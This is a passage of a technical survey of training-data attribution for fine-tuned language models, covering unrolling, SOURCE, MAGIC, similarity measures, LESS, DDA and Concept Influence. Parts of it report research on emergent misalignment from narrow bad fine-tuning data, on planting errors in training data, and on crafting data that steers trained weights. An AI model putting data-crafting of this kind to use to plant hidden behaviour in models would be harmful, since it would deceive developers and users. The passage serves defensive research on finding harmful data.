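$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta(1+\varepsilon)\nabla L(a,\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\nabla L(b,\theta_1)$$

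The first step gives dθ₁/dε = −η∇L(a, θ₀). In the second equation θ₁ appears twice, once on its own and once inside the gradient on b. Differentiating both gives:

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\varepsilon} = (I-\eta H_b)\,\frac{d\theta_1}{d\varepsilon} = -\eta\,(I-\eta H_b)\,\nabla L(a,\theta_0)$$

H_b is the Hessian of the loss on b at θ₁. The influence of a on the query is the dot product of this vector with the query's gradient at θ₂.

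TracIn leaves out the factor I − ηH_b. Extra weight on a slightly shifts the starting point of the step on b, which slightly changes the gradient on b. Along an eigenvector of H_b with curvature h, the step on b multiplies the effect of a by 1 − ηh. The effect usually shrinks if h is positive and grows if it is negative. The Hessian can also mix parameters, so the step on b may spread the effect of a to parameters that the step on a didn't change.

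In the earlier run on the numbers 9, 2 and 1, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each factor is 0.5. The unrolled derivative for the 9 is therefore 4.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, which is its actual effect. TracIn's sum gave 4.5. In a longer run, the product has one such factor for every step after the example is used. If training uses an example several times, its influence is the sum over those uses.

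### Stopping before the minimum

In the ridge regression with examples A and C, the curvature is 10 in A's direction and 2 in C's. Suppose both parameters start at zero and training stops early, after five steps on the full dataset with a learning rate of 0.05. The parameter that A affects reaches 97% of its value at the minimum, but the one that C affects reaches only 41%.

| Change in the query without the example | A | C |
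|---|---|---|
| Influence function at the final parameters | +0.078 | −0.636 |
| Unrolled derivative over the five steps | +0.065 | −0.295 |
| Actual change after repeating the five steps | +0.069 | −0.328 |

The influence function is nearly right for A but gives almost twice the correct value for C. It calculates how far C would move the parameters if training continued to the minimum, and five steps are too few to reach the minimum in a direction with low curvature.

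In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in linear and logistic regressions trained for only three epochs (passes over the data). Their approximation to unrolling predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, and the gap narrowed with longer training. These models have convex losses, so the complicated loss surface of a neural network can't explain the difference.

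### SOURCE

Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step. Storing them for 1,000 steps of training a seven-billion-parameter model would take 28 terabytes, even without the optimizer's running averages. As of 2024, the largest exactly unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters.

They propose SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradients and Hessian as constant within each one. The many factors of I − ηH in a segment then reduce to a simple function of the curvature. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ, SOURCE uses two quantities:

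$$S = e^{-\eta K\sigma}, \qquad R = \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

S is the share of an earlier effect that remains at the end of the segment. R replaces the 1/σ of an influence function and converts an example's average gradient in the segment into a change in the parameters. To find an example's total influence, SOURCE multiplies its effect in each segment by the S of every later segment and adds the results.

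With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, R is 0.1 for a curvature of 10, the same as 1/σ. For a curvature of 0.01, R is only 9.5, while 1/σ is 100. In very flat directions, R approaches ηK, as if the example's gradient had moved the parameters by the same amount at every step.

R behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so a damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with one segment. Researchers usually choose the damping by hand, but here it follows from the learning rate and the length of training. A shorter run implies more damping, which brings the scores closer to gradient dot products.

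The approximation is less accurate when gradients change quickly within a segment. In the five-step ridge example, SOURCE with one segment predicts a change of −0.286 for C, close to the unrolled derivative. For A it predicts only +0.045, because A's gradient rises from 0 to 0.75 over those steps. Using more segments would help but requires more checkpoints. SOURCE also averages over the positions an example could have within its segment, so it can distinguish early from late examples only if they are in different segments.

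Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and usually three segments, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. On a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, SOURCE scored 0.46, influence functions 0.30 and TracIn 0.20. Another unrolling method, HYDRA, sets the Hessians to zero and scored 0.16, which suggests that the effect of later steps matters. A version of SOURCE that averages the parameters within each segment takes less computation and scored 0.42.

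SOURCE also did best among the methods tested on fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models. The largest model had about 120 million parameters, so the evidence doesn't extend to current chat models.

Two further tests are relevant to fine-tuning. In the first, the networks trained for three epochs on data with many wrong labels or targets. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In the second, the networks trained on one dataset and then on another, and the researchers traced the final outputs back to the first dataset. SOURCE again performed well, because it can treat each stage as a segment. Tracing a model's outputs back to its SFT data after preference training is a similar problem, although preference training also uses a different loss.

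### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* calculates the unrolled derivative exactly, starting with the query's gradient at the end of training and working backwards. In the two-step example, it first multiplies ∇q(θ₂) by I − ηH_b and then takes the dot product with the gradient on a. Carrying the query's gradient backwards requires only one vector, however many training examples there are, so one pass gives every example's influence on the query. For Adam, the pass also differentiates through the running averages.

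The result is a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, here the weights of the examples. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that makes metagradients practical to compute. REPLAY saves the model's state at a few points and repeats parts of the training to recover the states in between. For a run of 1,024 steps, it could hold around 64 states instead of all 1,024, but it would have to run the training about three times. Every repetition must give identical results, so the software has to fix the order of the data and all other random choices.

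The researchers tested MAGIC on two kinds of language model fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia for four epochs. They also trained adapters for Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When a random 1% of Gemma's training data was removed, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

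MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20% of it. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of a large change still assumes that the effect is linear.

The comparison with earlier methods is not quite even, because they estimate something different. Each retrained model used the same starting values and data order as the original, so only the data differed. *MAGIC* calls this single-model attribution. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate what happens on average over many random runs, so part of their error comes from the particular run. MAGIC can also estimate that average by repeating the calculation for several runs, but each one adds computation.

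Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. If fine-tuning takes an hour, 100 separate queries would take 300 to 500 hours. But a query can be a weighted sum over many answers, like the harmfulness measure of Paulo and colleagues, so tracing one behaviour may need only one query.

### Smooth training

MAGIC is useful only if the model responds smoothly to changes in the weights of the examples, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Standard training often isn't this smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that its metagradients were often infinite, or too erratic to improve the training. They propose a test that trains the model with the original weights, with a small change to them, and with twice that change. If the query's value changes by very different amounts from the first run to the second and from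 the second to the third, the training isn't smooth enough.

One cause is Adam, which divides by the square root of a running average. When that average is close to zero, the slope of the operation can be enormous. In the language model experiments, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root. They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can make the attributed run smooth enough, although MAGIC then ignores the data in those steps. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it may often need less preparation. But if a developer has already fine-tuned a model in a way that isn't smooth, MAGIC can explain only a new model trained with a modified procedure.

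In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) tested metagradients by using them to create training data. They trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and rewarded each paraphrase according to its metagradient. They wanted GPT-2's weights to encode a tiny picture of the number 67 after training on the paraphrases. With metagradients computed through 96 steps of Adam, the second attempt got every pixel right.

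Metagradients computed with plain gradient descent did not work, even when Adam trained the final model. With a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient is just the gradient dot product. The failure suggests that the choice of optimizer matters more than one might expect from this one-step formula. Performance was only weakly related to the number of steps.

### Sharing the cost between queries

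*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation MAGIC needs when there are many queries. The influence scores form a table with one row per query and one column per training example. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of the queries' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their rows. If several queries depend on the same examples in similar proportions, a few such sums can describe all their rows.

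After each backward pass, the method approximates every row by the closest combination of the sums measured so far. Finding that combination requires the dot product of each unknown row with the measured sum. One forward pass through training gives these dot products for all the queries at once, by calculating how the final parameters would change if the examples' weights changed in proportion to the measured scores.

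Two versions, MAGE and SPELL, choose the sums differently. MAGE minimises the total squared error in the table, which gives more weight to queries with large influence scores. SPELL rescales the rows so that every query counts about equally, because LDS is an average over queries.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters for 256 steps on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. This table gives the results for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data.

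| Choice of backward passes | LDS with 50 passes | LDS with 100 passes | Relative error in the table with 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Random sums of queries | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| One query per pass | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

MAGIC, with all 500 passes, had an LDS of 0.995. SPELL therefore makes good use of a small number of passes but is much less accurate than MAGIC. Each backward pass also needs a forward pass, so 50 passes take more than a tenth of the compute of the full calculation. The experiments compare only ways of using metagradients, so they don't show whether SPELL with 50 passes would beat EK-FAC.

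The gap between MAGE and SPELL arises because the queries' rows differ in length by more than seven orders of magnitude. With 600 queries and 300 passes, MAGE had an LDS of 1.00 on the quarter of queries with the longest rows but 0.43 on the quarter with the shortest. SPELL scored 0.86 and 0.69 on the same quarters. Ranking the queries by the length of their own gradients gave almost the same order as ranking them by row length, so a developer can check for this imbalance before running any passes.

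### When only the final model is available

SOURCE needs checkpoints, and MAGIC needs the complete training procedure. When only the finished model is available, Wei and colleagues train it further with and without an example, and use the difference as the standard for measuring that example's influence.

They show that the usual gradient methods approximate this comparison when the extra training is short. Let R be the total loss on the training data, and replace it by a straight line around the final parameters, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance moved. The best move is −∇R/λ with the full dataset and −(∇R − ∇L(z))/λ without example z. The difference is ∇L(z)/λ, and its dot product with the query's gradient is the gradient similarity, apart from the scale. If the approximation to R includes its curvature, the effect of a small reduction in z's weight, per unit of weight, is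 instead:

$$\nabla q^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z) + \nabla^2 L(z)\,\Delta\big)$$

Here Δ is the change in the parameters that further training on the full dataset would produce. If the model has converged, Δ is zero and the expression is the damped influence function with its sign reversed. The derivation doesn't assume convergence or a convex loss. The Δ term corrects for stopping training early, and the usual methods omit it.

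Wei and colleagues tested the approximations on tabular, image and text data. In some tests, gradient dot products agreed well with the results of brief further training, but the agreement declined as that training continued. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as closely as dot products at their best. DataInf gave nearly the same scores as dot products, which fits the earlier calculation that it can correct too little for curvature.

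Agreement was much lower for a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Nearly all of the 50 training examples tested had almost no effect, and the same two were the most influential for almost every test review. One was the phrase "a fresh infusion". The measurements took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, so further training also takes too much computation to apply to every example in a large dataset.

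On two small regression datasets, scores from the same gradient methods were almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing an example and retraining from scratch. A method can therefore predict the effects of further training but fail to show what an example contributed to the original training.

### Choosing a standard

The model trained on 9, then 2, then 1, with a learning rate of 0.5, shows how much the standards can differ. Its final prediction is 2.125. The table shows how much leaving out the 9 lowers the prediction.

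| Standard | Fall | What it tells a developer | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same run without the 9 | 1.13 | How this model would have turned out | Whether another run would respond in the same way |
| Retrain in every possible order and average | 2.38 | What models tend to learn from the example | How much it affected this model |
| Train the finished model further in every order and average | 2.11 | How the model would respond to more training | Where its current behaviour came from |

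A developer who plans to remove some data and fine-tune again will probably use a new random order, so the average over runs is the best guide. Repeating the same run is more informative for explaining why one released model behaves as it does. Further training is better for deciding what to do next with a finished model. It may miss an example that the model has already learned completely, even one that greatly affected the model earlier, because the gradient on that example is then close to zero.

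Further training still requires the training data, so an outsider can use it only on models whose developers have released theirs.

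## Measuring similarity between two examples

Following each example through a training run takes too much computation for most searches of fine-tuning data, so researchers usually rank training examples by their similarity to the query at one set of parameters or at a few checkpoints. They can compare gradients, the model's internal activations or just the words, and these choices can produce very different rankings.

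### Seven measures

In this table, g and g′ are the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the query's answer, h and h′ are the model's hidden activations for the two texts, and e and e′ are the texts' vectors from a separate embedding model.

| Measure | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | g · g′ | A small step on the example would make the answer more probable |
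| Gradient cosine | g · g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖) | The gradients point in similar directions, whatever their lengths |
| Curvature-weighted product | g′ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g | Extra weight on the example would make the answer more probable, even after the other examples pull the parameters back |
| Norm of the eNTK block | ‖K(x′, x)‖ | A step on the example could change the query's logits a lot |
| Hidden-state similarity | cos(h, h′) | The model represents the two texts in similar ways |
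| Text embedding similarity | cos(e, e′) | A separate model represents the two texts in similar ways |
| Word overlap (BM25) | Given below | The texts share words, especially rare ones |

The norm of the eNTK block is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Squaring removes the signs, so the blocks 0.5I and −0.5I have the same norm, although they would move the query's logits in opposite directions. The norm can therefore show that two inputs interact, but not whether an example supports an answer.

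For hidden-state similarity, some researchers use the last token's activations and others average over the text. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) takes the activations from the model that the developer plans to train. This measure leaves out the model's errors, as the gradient of the output layer shows. For an answer of one token, that gradient is Ghᵀ, where G is the residual and h is the hidden state that predicts the token. The dot product of two such gradients is:

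$$(G\cdot G')\,(h\cdot h')$$

Suppose two training examples have the same prompt, but one has the answer "yes" and the other "no", and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The hidden states are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. The residuals are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with a dot product of −0.5, so training on one answer makes the other less probable.

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, adds up a score for each word w in the query:

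$$\text{BM25} = \sum_w n_q(w)\,\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{n_d(w)}{n_d(w)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell_d/\bar\ell\right)}$$

Here n_q(w) and n_d(w) are the numbers of times the word w appears in the query and the training text, IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, ℓ_d is the training text's length and ℓ̄ is the average length. The constant k₁ controls the effect of repetition, and b controls the effect of length. With k₁ = 1.2 and a text of average length, the fraction is 0.45 for one occurrence and only 0.89 for ten. BM25 and text embeddings do not use the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning does not change their scores for a given query text.

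### Length and fit

A gradient's length depends on how many tokens the text has, how badly the model fits them, and whether the software adds up the token losses or averages them. Suppose the query's gradient and every token's gradient have length 1. Suppose also that the gradients of relevant tokens point in the query's direction, and those of irrelevant tokens are at right angles to it and to one another.

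| Training text | Dot product, summed loss | Dot product, averaged loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 relevant token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 relevant and 99 irrelevant tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 relevant tokens | 100 | 1 | 1 |

If the loss is summed over tokens, long texts can dominate the ranking. Averaging it favours short texts, because the gradients of unrelated tokens partly cancel in a long text. Cosine similarity reduces the bias towards short texts but doesn't remove it. A very short text can still score ten times higher than a long one that contains the same relevant token.

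*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scales every gradient to unit length so that examples with very large gradients, such as those the model fits badly, don't dominate the rankings. The dot product of two scaled gradients is their cosine similarity, which, unlike the unscaled dot product, doesn't estimate the effect of a training step. For example, if the model already gives an answer a probability of 0.999, another step on that answer changes very little, but the cosine between its gradient and the query's can still be 1.

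Normalising the whole text also can't restore the contribution of individual tokens that the model has learned well. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares the usual cross-entropy loss with the negative of TRAK's log-odds, computed for each token. If p is the token's probability, the two gradients are related by:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

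The cross-entropy gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The gradient therefore approaches zero as p approaches 1, even if the token expresses the fact that the model learned. The log-odds gradient doesn't have this factor.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions that always return the same value, then searched for the documents responsible for each answer. In one setting with 50 documents per function, gradient dot products placed only 1% of the correct documents in the top 50. Using the log-odds gradient alone raised this to 35%, averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The modified scores are worse at estimating the effect of another training step, but they seem better at finding what the model has already learned.

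### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task. They had a few examples of the task and wanted to find the most useful 5% of a pool of about 270,000 training examples. Dot products heavily favoured short answers, since the loss was an average over tokens, so they used cosine. They also replaced the training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make:

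$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(z',\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

Here z′ is the target example, η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i, and Γ is Adam's update once its running averages include the gradient on z.

Adam's running averages depend on earlier training, so the method begins by training adapters on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saving a checkpoint after each. It then compresses each candidate's update to 8,192 numbers and compares it with the average gradient for each part of the target task. A candidate's final score is its highest score on any part, so a candidate that is useful for only one part can still score high.

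The table gives the scores of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on the selected data. Besides MMLU, it covers TyDi QA, which has questions in several languages, and BBH, which tests reasoning.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
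| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

The Adam adjustment explains only a small part of this improvement. When Xia and colleagues used the whole pool for the preliminary training, selection with Adam updates gave an average score of 50.5, compared with 49.7 for plain gradients and 46.0 for random selection. The preliminary training mattered more, since using gradients from the original model lowered the average from 49.3 to 46.2, about the same as random selection.

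### Later tests of gradient selection

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues compared gradients, hidden states and text embeddings using the same selection rule. For each measure, they divided a pool of training examples into ten groups by similarity to the target task, then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. Only with LESS gradients did the loss on the target examples rise consistently as similarity fell. But in the most similar group, text embeddings gave better task scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. With larger selections, random selection often did as well as the other methods.

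For attribution, the result for loss is more relevant, since the query is usually a log-probability. But predicting the effect of 500 similar examples is easier than finding the particular examples that caused an answer. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this difference. It replaced full gradients with output-layer gradients, which need only a forward pass, and this cut the time to process the pool from 56 hours to about 3 on one graphics processor.

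Selecting data with output-layer gradients gave benchmark scores that differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average across four models and five tasks. But when each method chose 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, only 3.7% of all the examples chosen were in both sets. The selected batches still had similar average gradients, which may explain how different examples produced similar models. The benchmarks are also not very sensitive to the choice of data, since scores with output-layer gradients differed from those with random selection by only 2.6 points on average. A good selection result is therefore weak evidence that a method scores individual examples correctly.

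Researchers also disagree about what makes two gradients similar. Xia and colleagues think LESS finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning. For a question in Bengali, it selected an English example of a similar question-answering task, while BM25 and hidden states selected Bengali texts from other tasks. Kim, Jung and colleagues tested this more directly in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) by writing the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice, and JSON (a structured data format).

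After a correction for noise, the average gradient cosine was about 0.4 between examples from different benchmarks with the same type of answer, but about zero between examples from the same benchmark with different types. In the data that Xia and colleagues released, LESS also favored examples with the target benchmark's type of answer. It chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool for MMLU, and examples with written reasoning at 2.4 times their share for BBH.

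The gradients may still measure influence correctly. Training on multiple-choice answers may make a model better at giving them, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often improves benchmark scores. But an influential example doesn't have to teach the same subject or skill as the output it influences. The experiments covered only English questions and three broad types of answer, so they don't show how much content matters in longer conversations.

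The same comparison can help find harmful data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies it to cases where a model becomes less safe during training, using gradients compressed to 64 numbers per layer.

### Word overlap compared with influence

BM25 takes far less computation than an influence function, so it would be useful to know how often the two select the same texts. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on OLMo2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2-1B, Gemma 3-1B and two sizes of GPT-2. Each model completed 100 short prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually". For each completion, the study ranked 100,000 web texts once by BM25 and once by the absolute size of their influence scores.

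The table gives the average overlap for OLMo2-1B.

| Comparison | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the top 100 of both rankings | 11% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 that are in the influence top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 that are in the BM25 top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| BM25's top 100 that are in the influence top 20,000 | about 80% | 20% |
| Influence's top 100 that are in the BM25 top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

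The rankings agreed far more than they would by chance, but most of their top texts differed. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt. For a prompt about opening a locked door, an irrelevant text about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by influence.

The other models showed the same asymmetry, at least near the top of the rankings. Anders and colleagues therefore suggest making a shortlist with BM25, then ranking it by influence. This could remove irrelevant matches like the Scrum text, but the shortlist could miss important examples. For OLMo2-1B, a shortlist of 1,000 texts would leave out 72% of the 100 most influential ones.

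Gradient dot products shared only 1% of their top 100 with BM25. Anders and colleagues conclude that agreement with word overlap increases as influence estimates improve. But agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct, and the researchers didn't retrain any models to check. Ranking by absolute size mixes texts that make the completion more probable with texts that make it less probable. The developers of several of these models haven't released their training data, so some of the 100,000 texts may never have influenced them.

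The models were also small. Grosse and colleagues found that influential texts shared words with the query in small models but themes in larger ones, so agreement with BM25 may fall as models grow.

BM25 works best when the query contains a distinctive name, as in the experiment with invented functions, where it reliably found the correct documents. A developer investigating why a model contradicts correct arithmetic would have no such name to search for. In the same experiment, as the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Comparing final hidden states worked poorly throughout.

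### Subtracting the base model's score

Two texts can have similar gradients because of something the model learned in pretraining, such as the usual style of a news report. Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA) tries to remove these similarities. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, average the gradient dot products over the checkpoints from fine-tuning and subtract the one from the base model, the model before fine-tuning:

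$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{\theta_i}(z) - \beta\,s_{\theta_0}(z)$$

Here, s is the gradient dot product between the training example and the query, θ₀ is the base model, and β sets the strength of the subtraction. With β = 1, an example whose dot product goes from 2.0 in the base model to an average of 1.2 during fine-tuning scores −0.8, and one that goes from 0.1 to an average of 0.9 scores +0.8. The full method also subtracts the score for correct answers from the score for answers with the error under investigation.

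To test it, Wu and colleagues planted errors in a dataset of news summaries, for example by changing "England" to "China" in half of the summaries that mentioned England. They fine-tuned three models with about seven billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, and searched for the altered examples that caused the models' errors. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat when "England" was changed to "China". The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen altered example ranks above an unaltered one.

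| Method | AUC | Share of the top 500 with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 59% | 21% |
| TracIn | 61% | 24% |
| BM25 | 78% | 51% |
| DDA without subtracting the base model | 68% | 16% |
| DDA without averaging over checkpoints | 85% | 46% |
| Full DDA | 93% | 71% |

DDA's AUC ranged from 82% to 94% across the three models and four kinds of planted error. Subtracting the base model's score helped more than averaging did.

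The new score is harder to interpret. TracIn would add the base model's dot product, which estimates the effect of the first training step, but DDA subtracts it. If the eNTK stayed fixed and fine-tuning shrank every error in the same proportion, subtracting the full base score would reverse the sign of every score. DDA therefore gives high scores to examples whose relationship with the query has become stronger during fine-tuning. This can help developers find newly learned errors, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if they removed the examples.

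### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the log-probability of an answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction v in the activations of one layer, such as a direction associated with "evil" answers. If a(x′) is the layer's activation on a test input x′, the query is v · a(x′). With a positive score for examples that strengthen the concept, its influence function is:

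$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x')\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This takes about as long to compute as ordinary influence. To find a cheaper version, Kowal and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is J(x′)ᵀv, and the training gradient is J(z)ᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Parameters in later layers don't affect the concept, so they drop out of the product:

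$$\text{score}(z) \approx -v^\top M\,\nabla_a L(z), \qquad M = J(x')\,J(z)^\top$$

M is a version of the eNTK block for activations instead of logits. Replacing M with the identity matrix as well leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which no longer depends on the test input. Two further shortcuts avoid gradients altogether:

- Projection Difference is v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y*)], where y is the training answer and y* is the model's own answer to the same prompt. It measures whether the training answer has more of the concept than the model's current answer.
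- Vector Filter is v · a(x, y). It measures how strongly the training example activates the concept, even if the model would already have given a similar answer.

These steps are approximate, and replacing M with the identity matrix can even change the sign of the score. Suppose v = (1, 0), the first row of M is (1, 0.5), and −∇ₐL is (0.2, −1). The score is −0.3 with M and +0.2 with the identity matrix. Using a difference in activations instead of the loss gradient adds another assumption. The shortcuts therefore need experimental support in addition to the derivation.

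Kowal and colleagues tested them on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model harmful on other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with adapters on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, retrained the model either without the highest-scoring ones or with only those, and had another language model rate the retrained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

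Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the evil score, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-scoring examples produced a higher evil score than training on all the data. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with a selected subset.

The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. They beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematical mistakes. Wrong calculations may not activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many of them changes the model's character.

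Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. The Concept Influence time excludes estimating the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that the two faster methods also need only the base model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

Concept Influence also seems less sensitive to incidental words. For one answer about violent revenge that mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Averaging over many scored answers, as Paulo and colleagues did to build their query, can also reduce this sensitivity. This requires a way to score the answers, but not a direction for the concept.

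The researchers also filtered a real dataset, OpenAssistant, in which about 2–3% of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same conversation score, with an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, therefore gave the best result here, although the evil scores were low on a 100-point scale even without filtering.

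## How well influence scores predict retraining

An influence score predicts how a fine-tuned model's output on a query would change if the training data changed. Researchers can check the prediction by changing the data, fine-tuning again and measuring the new output. This takes so much computation that in many studies researchers instead plant or label certain examples and test whether a method ranks them highly. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

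### Removing one example

In a leave-one-out test, researchers take a sample of training examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and correlate the actual changes in its outputs with the predicted changes. The test misses influence that near copies share, and it doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size.

*dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a software library and compares attribution methods on three language models. EK-FAC's rank correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.66 on the smallest model, 0.43 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.40 on OLMo-3-7B. TrackStar, which compresses the gradients, had correlations of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.37 on the same models.

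Changing the random seed can change a retrained model's output more than removing an example does. Suppose removing an example lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.01 on average, while the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one run with the example and one without it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, fourteen times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, half the effect, would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

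Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out tests as noisy rather than invalid. A low correlation may only mean that the researchers did too few runs. Training on one dataset can produce many models, so the query's number has a distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the training data. One can measure this difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

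These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A fine-tuning example could make a model refuse a request more consistently without changing the average log-probability of refusal much, and a test based on averages would miss this.

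The estimates are noisy too. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. A developer who repeats the fine-tuning on the same data may therefore get a different ranking of the training examples.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise. To calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers draw random subsets S₁ to S_M of the training data and train a model on each. They predict each model's output by adding the influence scores of the examples in its subset:

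$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } \sum_{i\in S_j}\text{score}(z_i) \text{ and } \bar q(S_j), \qquad j=1,\dots,M$$

Here q̄(Sⱼ) is the query's value after training on subset Sⱼ, averaged over several runs if the researchers have enough compute. They usually repeat the calculation for many queries and report the average.

Suppose training examples A, B, C and D have influence scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The model learns almost the same thing from A and B. The table shows all six subsets of two examples, with invented results for the retrained models.

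| Training subset | Sum of scores | Log-probability after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
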